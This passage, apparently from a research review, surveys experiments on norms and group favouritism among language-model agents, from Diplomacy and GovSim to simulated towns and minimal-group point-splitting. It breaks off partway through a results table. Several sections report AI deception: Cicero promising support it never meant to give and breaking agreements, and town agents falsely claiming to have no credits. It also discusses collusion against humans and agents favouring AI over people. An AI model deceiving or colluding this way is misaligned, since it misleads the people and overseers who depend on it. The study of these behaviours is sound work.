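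The board game Diplomacy, played with people, is another such test, because players gain supply centres at one another's expense. Meta's system Cicero learned partly from human games and negotiates in written messages. In 24 games described in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), it finished with more supply centres than the human players on average. The study also calls it relatively cooperative. However, *AI Deception* (2023) documents games in which Cicero promised people support that it never intended to give, and broke agreements when that helped it win. Human players also betray one another in Diplomacy, and the rules allow it, so these betrayals are weak evidence about how Cicero would behave elsewhere. But they show that making an agent play like people does not protect people from deception in a setting where they deceive one another.

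*Playing Against the Machine* (2026) reports an experiment in which 234 people played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, most of them against GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI. In each round of this game, a player earns more by defecting, but both players earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. A chat before play raised cooperation with the AI from 49% to 84%, and people who could chat tended to cooperate with it unconditionally. GPT-5.2 could have exploited them, but it opened by cooperating and rarely defected first. Concern for the other player would produce this behaviour, but so would caution, since a partner might retaliate in later rounds. GPT-5.2 also learned its habits from human writing and its developers' training, whereas the agents in Coins learned theirs by playing one another.

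## Norms that form among language-model agents

Language-model agents can pick up norms from one another without further training. These norms may come from the model's training text, from instructions in the prompt or from the interaction itself. The source matters to people outside the group because a norm from human writing may already cover them, whereas agents that work out a norm among themselves have no particular reason to include them. The best-known societies of language-model agents include no being outside the interaction whose interests the agents could harm, although a few come close to including one.

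### The naming game

The simplest norm to study is a convention. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had 24 copies of a language model play the naming game. Each turn, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't, and each then learns what its partner picked. An agent's prompt contains its last five interactions and an instruction to maximise its own points. The prompt doesn't mention a wider population, so agents have no reason to seek agreement with anyone but their current partner.

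At first most pairs fail, and several letters are about equally popular. Agents that succeed almost always keep their letter, while agents that fail usually switch, so a letter with a small lead spreads quickly. With three of the four models tested, the whole population was using one letter by round 15. The oldest model, Llama 2, took longer. Populations of 200 agents also agreed on one letter, as did populations choosing from 26 letters.

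The ten letters are interchangeable, yet some won much more often than others. This is partly because some models prefer certain letters from the start, but a bias also appeared among agents that had shown none individually. Ashery and colleagues traced how such a bias arose when Llama 3.1 agents chose between Q and M. The agents picked M 50.8% of the time in their first interaction and 48.7% in their second, neither significantly different from an even split, but 56.3% in their third.

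The bias arose because the agents reacted differently to mirror-image histories. After failing with M and then Q, agents went back to M in 85% of cases, but after failing with Q and then M, they went back to Q in only 45%. M therefore gained a slight lead, and more agents succeeded with it, which led them to keep using it. Tests of single agents with no history would have found no bias.

### How a few agents can overturn a convention

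Ashery and colleagues then took populations that had already agreed on a letter and added agents that always used the other one. The share of these committed agents needed to convert everyone else ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter was already in use. With Llama 3, a single committed agent in a population of 48 could make the others abandon the weaker letter. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned their weaker letter without any committed agents. Comparable experiments with people point to a threshold of about 25%.

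Someone who kept insisting on a name, including an attacker, might be able to change an agent society's naming convention. But a committed minority would probably find it harder to spread a norm of giving up resources for outsiders, because that norm, unlike a new name, would leave the agents worse off.

### How group size changes the outcome

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied much larger populations in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. Calling a language model for every move would have been too expensive, so they first measured how likely each model was to choose either of two words with social meanings, such as "her" and "his", after every possible history. With a memory of five interactions, there are 1,365 such histories. They then used these probabilities to run the simulations.

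Larger groups were more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", groups of three settled on "African" in 60% of simulations, groups of ten in 72%, groups of 100 in 98% and groups of 1,000 in nearly all. Interaction could also reverse a preference. Individual Llama agents favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

For a very large population, Flint and colleagues describe the change over time as

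dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

where x_k is the fraction of agents with history k, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with history i will have history k after meeting an agent with history j. The first term counts agents whose history stops being k, and the second counts those whose history becomes k. In a small group, a few lucky matches can make either word win. In a large one, luck averages out and the equation determines the winner. The size at which this happens varied from two agents to roughly 10,000, depending on the model and the words. In a few cases, large populations never agreed.

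"Misalignment" in the title means a mismatch between individual and group preferences, not a conflict with human values. The words the agents settle on are only labels in this game, so a population that settles on "African" isn't treating anyone better or worse. The result matters more as a warning about testing, because an experiment with ten agents may not predict what 1,000 will do.

### Recall or interaction

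The naming game is well known in social science, and the models' training data may include descriptions of it. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the models recognise the game and reproduce conventions from their training text. In a published reply, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) accept that such contamination is a concern and may rule out some experiments, but maintain that researchers can still study how populations of agents organise themselves and how this differs between models.

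The reply is more convincing about which word wins than about why agents agree at all. A model that recalls the published results could infer that players should converge, but those results don't favour M over Q. Flint and colleagues also know of no standard naming-game model in which a group reverses its members' preference, so the agents are very unlikely to have copied that from the literature. Even so, a model's reaction to a given history comes from its training, and in these experiments interaction amplifies such reactions into a shared convention.

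*Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in which agents reached consensus by adopting the most popular view. Two follow-up studies suggest that the same tendency can lead models to accept wrong answers and unsafe values. If so, a model that treats people well on its own might treat them worse among agents that treat people poorly.

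### Generosity across generations

In the donor game of Vallinder and Hughes, following a norm requires giving something up. Agents start with 10 units, and a recipient gets twice what the donor gives. No two agents meet again, so the recipient can't give anything back to the donor. But donors see what the recipient gave in the previous round, what that recipient's partner had given before, and so on for up to three steps. A reputation for generosity can therefore bring an agent larger donations later.

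The three models, all from 2024, received the same instructions but behaved very differently over ten generations. The table also shows the opening gift in one agent's strategy from the last generation, and the use of punishment in a variant where donors could spend resources to reduce the recipient's.

| Model | Cooperation over five runs | Opening gift | Encounters with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
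| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | grew in three | 62% | 0.06% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | often rose, then crashed | "moderate" | 14.29% |
| GPT-4o | declined in all five | 6% | 1.65% |

Punishment made Gemini's populations poorer, while Claude's became somewhat richer despite hardly using it.

Since the instructions were identical, the differences between models must come largely from training. Chance also played a part, as only three of the five Claude runs succeeded. In those three, the first generation gave away 50 to 54% on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the two failures. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a population needs a minimum of early generosity to succeed, though five runs are too few to establish a threshold. New Claude agents also often gave more than the survivors whose advice they had read, which is consistent with the biased drift that Vallinder and Hughes could not rule out.

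The opening gift is the closest these strategies come to a rule about strangers, because nobody has a record in the first round. If the agents treated a newcomer the same way, the Claude agent would give 62% of its units and the GPT-4o agent would give 6%. But the agents wrote their opening rules for a round in which every recipient is a fellow member and the next donor will see what they gave, so a generous opening may simply be a way to build a reputation.

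Reputation also works only if agents judge one another well. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* studies self-interested agents that share their judgements as gossip. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) reports that current language models tend to be too forgiving as judges and can fail to prevent exploitation in the long run. Such judges might also let an agent keep its good standing after it mistreated a person.

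Vallinder and Hughes warn that more cooperation among agents is not always good for people. For example, agents representing competing firms could cooperate to raise prices. The game has no customers, so it cannot show this kind of harm. They write that it is an open question how to produce agents that cooperate when it benefits society but refuse to collude against humans.

### Sharing a resource

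*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, which tests restraint instead of giving. In one scenario, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents privately choose their catches, see what everyone took and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fishery collapses. When the lake is full, the agents can take 50 tons a month between them, or 10 each, without depleting it. Two other scenarios use the same arithmetic for sheep on a pasture and factories beside a river.

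Many of the 15 models exhausted the resource almost immediately. GPT-4o did best, sustaining it for the full 12 months in 53.3% of runs. Conversation reduced overuse by 21%. Piatti and colleagues attribute most failures to the models' inability to work out the long-term effects of their catches.

Agents did better when the prompt asked them to consider what would happen if everyone acted alike, a form of moral reasoning called universalization. But *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) shows that this prompt also includes the maximum amount that can be taken before the resource shrinks. The improvement may therefore come from having that number rather than from the moral reasoning.

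GovSim has included an outsider only as a threat. In one test, a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit joined four established agents after three months, with no knowledge of what had happened before. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, though in one run the four persuaded the newcomer to take less. The experiment measured whether the norm protected the group from the newcomer, not whether the group would leave a fair share for a newcomer who needed one. The river scenario also leaves out outsiders whom the group could harm. It has no village downstream, so the factories' pollution harms only the factories.

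### Voting on whom to exclude

GovSim's original agents could talk but couldn't make rules that bound one another. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents write laws as short computer programs and enact them by majority vote. The study used eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each of the five agents in a fishery needed seven units of fish per round and left permanently if its savings couldn't cover a shortfall.

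When fish were plentiful, nobody starved and the fishery lasted all 12 rounds in 75% of runs with laws, compared with 52.5% of runs without them. That difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. When the lake declined until it could feed only four agents, this outcome was almost as rare with laws (2.5%) as without them (0%).

Removing one member early could have saved the rest. Agents often proposed this, and laws whose preview named the member to be removed made up 16.9% of proposals, but only 1.6% of those laws passed. To find out why, Rehm presented the same removal law in different ways. It won 8% of votes when the preview named the victim and 55% when the removal would take effect only in a future crisis. Adding one sentence could raise agents' approval of their own removal from 2.5% to 91%.

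The models' reluctance to exclude a member may have come from their training, but the form of the ballot and the wording of the prompt largely determined whether they acted on it. Self-interest mattered too. One Qwen model supported the removal laws it had written 85% of the time when the preview named another agent and 3% when it named the model itself. A starting reserve of 100 units also changed what agents proposed. They mostly redistributed it instead of exiling anyone, and all five members survived in ten of 40 runs.

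A similar preview would do little to help people outside the community. It covers catches, accounts, penalties and membership, so it would list no victim for a law that harmed outsiders. Rehm's results suggest that agents approve harmful laws more readily when the preview lists no victim, although the study tested only harm to members.

### Towns that ended in order or collapse

In May 2026, news outlets reported on simulated towns of AI agents, some of which ended in order and others in destruction. The primary report is *Emergence World*, by Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) at the company Emergence AI. It describes five towns, each with ten agents, that ran for 15 days. Agents could hold votes, write blog posts, trade credits, burn down buildings and steal. They died if they ran out of energy or if the others voted to delete them. The towns had the same roles, rules and starting conditions,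 and differed only in the model used. The counts of 683 and two crimes below come from Fortune (2026).

| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, all dead within four days | many |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 |
| mixture of all four | 3 | 237 |

The rules against theft, violence, arson and deception came from the prompt, not the agents, and were repeated in the town's constitution and the descriptions of individual tools. Obedience in the Claude town is therefore evidence that the model follows instructions, not that a norm emerged. The agents added 32 articles to their constitution, including a tax on inaction, but Akkil and colleagues did not measure whether the agents obeyed them.

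The Claude town also had the most confirmed deception. In 18 cases, agents told others they had no credits left and would shut down, although the ledger showed they still had some. So an absence of violence is weak evidence that agents give much weight to one another's interests.

Akkil and colleagues argue that agents adapt to the norms around them. Crimes made up 4.6% of Grok agents' actions in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed town. For Claude agents, the share was zero in their own town and 0.04% in the mixed one, or only three crimes in 8,168 actions. These figures come from one representative run of each town. Akkil and colleagues report that repeated runs looked broadly similar, but they present the results as illustrations rather than causal findings.

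Agents in these towns received live news and weather and had limited internet access, so they could conceivably have affected people outside. But no humans lived in the towns, and all 11 of the study's measures concern the agents and their institutions.

### How far to trust these experiments

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) raises a broader objection. Its September 2026 version audits 576 simulations from 350 papers against six requirements:

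- agents have varied backgrounds
- they respond to one another, not to statistics that researchers supply
- they keep and update memories
- the prompt does not steer them towards a result
- they do not recognise the experiment
- researchers compare the results with data about real people, not just with theory.

The audit found that 91.1% of simulations broke at least one of six requirements and only 14 met them all. Six recent models correctly identified the purpose of the experiment in 65.2% of cases, compared with 50.8% in an earlier pilot with older models and fewer papers. When the researchers repeated five well-known experiments under stricter conditions, the reported effects often disappeared or reversed.

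The audit mainly concerns claims that such simulations resemble human society, so some of its requirements matter less when the question is how AI agents themselves behave. For example, a population of identical copies may accurately model a company's software, even though it is a poor model of a village.

Agents' ability to recognise experiments remains a serious problem for any test of moral consideration. A model that recognises a sharing game may be generous because it is being tested for generosity, then behave differently when it divides computing time in a real job. Among simulations of public goods and shared resources that could be assessed, only 10.5% met the requirement that agents not recognise the experiment, and no simulations of bargaining and dictator games did. Open-ended agent societies met it in 87.5% of cases, but so much happens in them at once that researchers struggle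 to tell what produced a norm.

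## Experiments on group favouritism among language-model agents

A language model can favour one group over another before it has interacted with anyone, because it learned from text in which people constantly do so. Interaction with other agents may then strengthen, weaken or reverse this tendency. Two large studies from 2026 reach different conclusions about the main cause of favouritism. One attributes it to the group names that agents see, and the other mainly to how agents have seen their own group behave. Hiding the names would remove most of the problem if they are the cause. If agents instead copy what they observe, their treatment of outsiders depends on the norm around them, and a fair norm could spread as easily as an unfair one.

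### Group bias in single models

In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models write sentences beginning "We are" or "They are". A separate program rated each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. Among the 56 models that could write a sentence from the phrase alone, the odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher after "We are", and the odds of a negative one were 115% higher after "They are". For example, if 40% of the "They are" sentences were positive, about 56% of the "We are" sentences would be.

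Human-written sentences in the web text used to train models had the same bias, with figures of 68% and 70%, so the models probably learned it there. Further training can strengthen or weaken the bias. Models tuned to follow instructions or suit users' preferences were generally less biased. When Hu and colleagues trained some older models further on posts by US Republicans and Democrats, the two figures rose from 86% and 83% to 361% and 550%. When they removed the positive "we" sentences and negative "they" sentences from the posts before training one small model, its bias stayed at about its original level or fell below it.

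A model can write a flattering sentence about "us" without taking anything from anyone, so this test does not show how it would divide something between groups. The "we" is also often a human group, as in a sentence about talented young people, so the results do not show that the models count other AI systems as "us" and people as "them".

### Visible labels among interacting agents

Lee (2026), in *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, tested whether in-group bias affects how agents treat one another. Lee ran 360 simulations with six small open models. Each simulation had 20 agents and lasted 500 turns. Half of the agents belonged to a group called Kappa and half to one called Tilon, both meaningless names.

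On each turn, one agent met a randomly chosen partner. It could compliment or criticise its partner, cooperate, offer an alliance, reply neutrally, or gossip about a third agent. The simulation scored each agent's trust in every other agent from 0 to 1, starting at 0.5. A compliment raised both agents' trust in each other by 0.15, cooperation raised it by 0.20, and a neutral reply left it unchanged. Agents saw their own trust scores before they acted.

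Lee compared simulations in which agents could see group labels with others in which they could not. In a third version, agents could again see the labels, but each could cooperate or offer an alliance only twice in every ten of its turns. The table shows agents' average trust in their own group minus their average trust in the other, for four of the models.

| Model | Labels hidden | Labels visible | Labels visible, cooperation rationed |
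|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | −0.003 | 0.100 | 0.062 |
| Falcon | −0.002 | 0.046 | 0.043 |
| Llama | −0.002 | 0.033 | 0.009 |
| OLMo | −0.005 | 0.014 | 0.000 |

All six models favoured their own group when labels were visible, and none did when labels were hidden. The agents rarely attacked the other group, but they were warmer to their own. For example, in two consecutive turns, a Qwen3 agent met two others that it trusted equally. It complimented the one from its own group and gave the other a neutral greeting. Gossip and criticism did not increase when labels became visible, so someone who only counted hostile actions would miss the favouritism. Lee points out that an auditor has to check who receives each action to find it.

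Lee also gave agents an alternative prompt that described group cohesion and competition as strategically important. If the agents had merely been obeying a hint to take sides, this prompt should have increased their bias. Instead, the bias shrank in four of the six models, partly because three of them now complimented almost everyone. When agents saw only their own label and their current partner's, a much fainter cue, they kept between 34% and 80% of the bias.

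The size of the trust gap depends heavily on the simulation's rules. In Lee's calibration, agents that complimented their own group 10 percentage points more often than the other had a gap of about 0.12. Roughly half of that gap came from the rule that a compliment also raises the recipient's trust, so the direction of the bias is more informative than its size.

Rationing cooperation did not increase favouritism in any model, contrary to what theories of conflict over resources might suggest. However, the ration never required Lee's agents to give anything up for another agent, because they gained nothing by saving unused offers and could still give compliments without losing anything.

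Lee's design also cannot fully separate the effect of the labels from the effect of earlier interactions between the agents. Each agent acted only about 25 times on average, spread over 19 possible partners, so most pairs had little history. But later prompts included trust scores from earlier turns, so a small initial preference could grow over time.

### Separating labels from history

In October 2026, Chen published a study designed to separate these causes. It covers 15 OpenAI models and three of Anthropic's Claudes. Eight agents first receive neutral names, A1 to A8, and each join one of two groups with arbitrary labels such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divides ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and a log records the results.

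Each agent then makes a series of single choices between two candidates, one from each group. Every choice is a separate call to the model, so an agent has no memory of its previous answers. The choices come in pairs that differ in exactly one respect, such as whether the agent sees the log or the labels. Favouritism F is the number of points given to the in-group candidate minus the number given to the out-group candidate. Two differences then separate the causes:

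- label effect = F(labels, no history) − F(no labels, no history)
- history effect = F(labels and history) − F(labels, no history).

Suppose an agent that sees neither labels nor history gives each candidate 3 points and keeps 4. With labels, it gives 4 to its own side and 2 to the other, so the label effect is 2. When it also sees the log, it gives 8 and 1. Favouritism rises from 2 to 7, so the history effect is 5.

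Chen ran this comparison in a free version, where agents give away all ten points, and a costly version, where they can keep some.

### When giving has a cost

The results of the two versions differ sharply. The table gives both effects, in points out of ten, for four of the models.

| Model | Label effect, free | Label effect, costly | History effect, free | History effect, costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
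| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 0.42 | 3.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.24 | 4.36 | 0.76 | 5.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 0.43 | 7.75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 1.91 | 4.45 |

In the free version, labels seem to explain almost all of the favouritism. In the costly version, the typical label effect drops from about 6 points to about 2, and history becomes the main cause. The history effect was between about 3.5 and 8 points in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the label and history effects in the costly version add up to 10 points, so after ten rounds it gave almost everything to the candidate from its own group.

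History appears unimportant in the free version partly because agents already give nine points to one side on the basis of the label alone, which leaves little room for ten rounds of favouritism to add more. The wording of the free task also encourages extreme choices. When Chen deleted only the sentence telling agents that they would receive nothing either way, the share of splits that gave everything to one side fell from more than half to a quarter. Adding the option to keep points reduced it to zero.

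Part of the contrast, however, arises because a gap in points cannot be larger than the number of points given away. An agent that keeps seven points and gives the other three to its own side has a gap of only 3, even though the other side gets nothing. Without a history, most models kept between 3.4 and 8.7 points, so they may have strongly favoured their own side in what they gave even if the label effect was only 2. With a history, they kept at most 2.8 points, which left more to divide unequally. The history effect therefore reflects both greater generosity and a preference about who benefits from it.

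That greater generosity is itself a kind of learned norm, but in most of these societies agents directed it largely at their own group. It may also have been easy to learn, because the experiments that followed this comparison used the free version for the ten rounds of sharing. The agents therefore saw in the log that others had been generous without anyone giving anything up.

More rounds produced more favouritism, up to a limit that varied by model. GPT-5.6 Terra was close to its limit after two rounds, while GPT-4.1 was still becoming more partial after ten. The effect was smaller in larger societies. With GPT-4.1 mini, it fell from 5.95 points with two agents per group to 3.49 with nine, perhaps because it was harder to tell from the log which group each agent belonged to.

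### Scripted histories

To find out what agents learn from a history, Chen replaced the real logs with invented ones. In the first three, each group favours itself, everyone splits evenly, or the agent's own group favours the other group. In a fourth, groups generally favour themselves, but the two candidates are exceptions: the one from the agent's own group has always given the agent 0 to 2 points, and the one from the other group has always given it 8 to 10. Agents then made a costly choice without seeing labels, though they could recognise the candidates by name.

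| Model | Groups favour themselves | Everyone splits evenly | Own group favours the other | Candidates' records contradict the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

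A negative number means that the agent gave more to the other group. Depending on the history it saw, GPT-5.6 Terra gave about nine points more to its own group or about nine more to the other. All 18 models favoured the other group after watching their own group do so, and favouritism nearly vanished after a history of even splits. A fixed loyalty to the in-group does not easily explain these results. Reciting Tajfel's minimal-group results would not explain them either, since those results would not lead an agent to favour the out-group.

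GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were exceptions in the unscripted societies. Both split points evenly from the first round, Astra in 590 of 592 replies, and showed virtually no favouritism with or without a history. Yet both readily took sides after reading a scripted history of favouritism. Their fairness had sustained itself because agents that start with even splits have only even splits to copy from one another. Equal treatment of both groups in a society of Astra agents is therefore weak evidence of how Astra would behave among agents that show favouritism.

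Claude Opus 5.5 showed little favouritism after watching its group favour itself, but it followed its group's example when that meant giving more to outsiders. Developers would presumably want this pattern, and it shows that a model can copy others selectively. Chen does not identify what in the model's training produced this asymmetry.

Two of the scripts show agents only part of the history in which groups favour themselves, either the agent's own past choices or everyone else's. Astra barely reacted to its own choices (0.23) but followed those of others (4.96). GPT-4.1 mini favoured its group after seeing either its own choices (5.07) or those of others (4.21). In many models, then, an agent's own past choices can be enough to keep it favouring its group, without any example from other members.

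### Strangers, newcomers and individual records

Agents also applied what they had learned to members they had never met. Chen added one line to the log about two newcomers, one with each label, who had not interacted with anyone. When GPT-4.1 mini had the option to keep points, its history increased its favouritism between these strangers by 3.49 points, almost as much as between familiar agents. The same happened in 13 of the 15 OpenAI models.

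The agents needed labels to favour their own side among strangers. When Chen hid the labels, agents that had played together still favoured their own side, but when Chen also gave the same candidates new names, that favouritism fell to about zero in 14 of the 15 models. The agents had been recognising individuals by name and recalling which side each was on, so the favouritism that remained without labels was not evidence of a lasting group bias.

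An individual's record could outweigh the group pattern. In the script with contradictory records, the 11 stronger OpenAI models gave more to the generous outsider than to the stingy member of their own group, while the four smallest still favoured their own group. Visible labels could reverse the preference for the generous outsider. GPT-4.1 favoured the outsider by 1.62 points when labels were hidden, but favoured the stingy member of its own group by about 0.5 points when they were visible.

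Newcomers have no such record, and belonging to the group helped them little without one. When agents changed groups and their new peers had to choose between a newcomer and an established member, the peers in 11 of the 15 models gave about nine points to the established member and one to the newcomer. Chen describes newcomers as starting without a record rather than facing hostility, though the difference may not matter much to someone who needs a share that day.

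### Conformity or identity

In Lee's view, favouritism is a social identity that models have absorbed from human writing, and visible labels activate it. Chen argues that agents conform to behaviour they have observed, use labels to extend it to strangers, and make exceptions for individuals whose records they know.

The two studies are easier to reconcile than these explanations suggest. Lee's agents could be warm or neutral without giving anything up, and Chen also found large label effects under that condition. Lee found that favouritism disappears when labels are hidden, which fits both accounts because agents without labels could neither identify with a group nor notice that groups were behaving differently.

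Some of Chen's further experiments support conformity as the explanation for favouritism. After agents moved to another group, those running on 14 of the 15 models favoured strangers with the new label over strangers with the old one, which would be unexpected if they were deeply attached to the original group. In another experiment, two members of an agent's own group mistreated it for five rounds while the rest accepted this. When the rest then publicly reprimanded the two, the agent's favouritism recovered more than it did after an apology or the return of the stolen points. On GPT-5.6 Terra, later favouritism was 9.3 points after a reprimand, 6.9 after the points were returned, 6.1 after an apology and 2.3 if nothing happened.

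Conformity also affected whether agents punished wrongdoing. When a group member cheated in a tournament, agents on most models would give up a point to publicly disown the cheater. If the rest of the group excused the cheating, the share of agents willing to do this fell to 44% on GPT-4.1, 42% on GPT-4o and 8% on the reasoning model o3.

Chen predicted that agents would become more generous to the whole group after a tournament winner shared the prize, but they changed only how they treated the winner. Agents seem to infer a norm from repeated behaviour and treat one kind act as information about the individual who did it.

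Calling this behaviour "conformity" may still assume too much about the agents' reasons. Language models learn by continuing patterns in text, so agents shown a log in which points always go the same way may just be continuing the pattern. That doesn't explain why the stronger models broke the pattern to reward a generous outsider, but reciprocity might. When asked why they turned down a free move to a richer group, agents mostly said that members of their own group had returned their support. Chen's core tests don't vary whether the recipient will learn of the decision, so agents may have given points hoping for something in return. The tests also don't include questions about what agents believe one ought to do, which Muralidharan, Kwak and An consider necessary for telling a norm from imitation.

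Each result also rests on only four to eight independent samples, despite the study's 3.3 million model calls, because agents in one society share a history and the whole society counts as one sample. Rewriting the prompt in plain prose reduced the history effect on GPT-4.1 mini from 3.77 to −0.10. The claim about history is most secure for nine stronger models, which had an effect above 2 points under all four wordings tested. Fifteen of the 18 models came from one company, and Chen ran only six of the tests on the Claude models.

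### What other experiments add

Labels can divide agents even when they share a goal. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026), groups of 9 to 25 agents from several model families had to elect a leader or vote members out one at a time. All the agents in a group succeeded or failed together, and none gained by supporting its own family. In each round, every agent voted and sent messages to two others of its choice.

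Del Giudice and colleagues found that agents that came to agree with one another shared a label in all 24 experiments with visible family names and in none of the 12 without them. When the researchers shuffled the names, so that one model might have another's, factions formed around the false names rather than the actual models. Factions also formed around colour names.

These factions may have begun as attempts to coordinate. When no candidate is best, voters have little basis for choosing, and "vote for someone from our family" is an obvious way to narrow the choice. It worked poorly because every family could do the same. Groups with visible names took 30% more rounds on average, and their success rate fell from 96% to 81%.

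Group membership also affects whose answers agents accept. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 open models questions with one right answer, along with the unanimous wrong answer of seven other participants. Without group labels, the models switched to the wrong answer in 13.3% of trials. The figure rose to 16.7% when the seven belonged to the model's own group and fell to 7.6% when they belonged to another. In a comparable human experiment they cite, the corresponding figures were 32%, 58% and 8%, so the models were much less likely than people to adopt their own group's wrong answer.

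When a single outsider gave the right answer, models followed a wrong majority from their own group more often, in 21.4% of trials. But when Soffer and colleagues told the models to reason step by step before answering, most of the group effects shrank and were no longer statistically significant. Much of the bias may therefore affect only quick answers. However, the experiment tested factual questions, and reasoning might not have the same effect on decisions about who gets what.

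Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Tribe*, found a similar preference when agents had detailed personas instead of group names. An agent heard two different wrong answers, one from a peer with a similar persona and one from a peer with a dissimilar persona. It accepted the similar peer's answer more often, and this preference grew as the personas became more alike. Removing the persona descriptions nearly eliminated the difference. Lei and colleagues tried three remedies, and the most effective was telling agents to ignore identity and judge arguments on their merits.

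One experiment found almost no group bias, even though its prompt encouraged it. In *Emergent Kin-Based Behavior in LLM Artificial Societies*, Moroni, Prefumo and colleagues put GPT-4o-mini agents on a grid where they had to collect sugar to survive. Each agent inherited a number from its parent, and the prompt said that a larger difference between two agents' numbers made them more aggressive towards each other. An agent could attack a neighbour, and the loser died and the winner took all its sugar. The difference in numbers explained less than 0.1% of the variation in decisions to attack. Agents attacked more often when they had more sugar than their target, although they could not see how much the target had.

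This fits Chen's finding that labels matter less when the decider has something to lose. GPT-4o-mini also showed small effects in that task, 1.53 points for the label and 0.73 for history. But a number on a sliding scale is a weaker cue than a group name, and the agents had no record of relatives sparing one another to copy. They might have discriminated more if they had seen others do it.

*Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* varies the strength of a built-in group bias and the share of simulated learners that have it. Depending on the combination, the population splits into camps unrelated to group labels, camps that match the labels in both trust and opinion, or groups that distrust each other whatever their opinions.

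### What carries over to humans only by inference

All the groups in Chen's study were made up of AI agents, and each stranger carried the label of a group whose behaviour the deciding agent had already seen. A person joining an agent society for the first time would be human and would come from a group the agents had not seen before. If the log contains only dealings between agents, it holds no pattern for how to treat people, and the agents may do whatever their model does by default.

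Chen's experiment with the tournament prize suggests that one good example would not be enough to make agents treat people fairly, if agents conform in how they treat people as they do with each other. The result about excusing a cheat suggests that agents might stop penalising the mistreatment of a person if their peers made excuses for it. Both are extrapolations from games in which every victim and beneficiary was an agent.

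"Human" is also far from an arbitrary label, and what models learned about people in training could outweigh a norm learned over ten rounds. The experiment by Soffer and colleagues hints at this, since models discounted a wrong majority from another colour group or model family but did not significantly discount one labelled human. However, the experiment tested whether models would believe people, not whether they would give things up for them.

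One of Chen's results about need bears more directly on moral consideration. Chen showed agents how wealthy each candidate was. In 11 of the 15 models, agents without a history gave the poorer of two strangers 1.1 to 2.1 points more than the richer one, although the tendency was not statistically reliable across models as a whole. Once agents had a history, the recipient's wealth made almost no difference in 12 of the 15. A language model may therefore give some weight to need at first and stop doing so after a few rounds with other agents. If the same happened when the poorer party was a human, interaction among agents would have weakened a form of consideration the model already had.

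## Experiments in which humans are the other group

A few experiments compare how language models treat humans with how they treat other AI agents. In the most direct one, agents that favoured their own group over other agents stopped doing so when they learned that the other group was human. In other studies, however, models adopted wrong answers more often from AI assistants than from people, tended to prefer AI-written text, and in some hypothetical choices ranked an AI's welfare above a person's. None of these studies let a society of agents develop its own norms before meeting humans, so the results mostly reflect the models' training.

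### Dividing points between agents and humans

In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang and colleagues gave a minimal-group task to 64 agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. In one condition, they split the agents at random into two groups of 32. In the other, they put all 64 agents in one group and told them that everyone in the other group was human, though these humans existed only as descriptions in the prompt.

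In each trial, an agent chose one of 13 ways to divide points between two recipients, knowing only which group each belonged to. The agent itself received nothing. The table shows five of the 13 options from one version of the task.

| Column | 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First recipient | 12 | 6 | 0 | −9 | −21 |
| Second recipient | −21 | −9 | 0 | 6 | 12 |

When the recipients came from different groups, the first was always from the agent's own group, so a low column number means the agent favoured its own group. Column 7 gives both recipients 0. Column 1 gives the recipient from the agent's own group 12 and the other recipient −21, so their combined total is 9 points lower than in column 7.

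Two further versions changed how favouritism affects the two recipients' total. In the first, favouritism leaves the total unchanged, since column 1 gives 18 to one recipient and 6 to the other, while column 7 gives 12 to each. In the second, it raises the total, since column 1 gives 19 and −14, while column 7 gives −2 to each. The next table shows the average column that agents chose in each version. Its second column is a baseline from the all-agent condition, where group loyalty gave no reason to prefer either recipient.

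| Effect of favouritism on the total | Both recipients from own group | Other group made up of agents | Other group made up of humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| lowers it | 6.78 | 4.67 | 6.73 |
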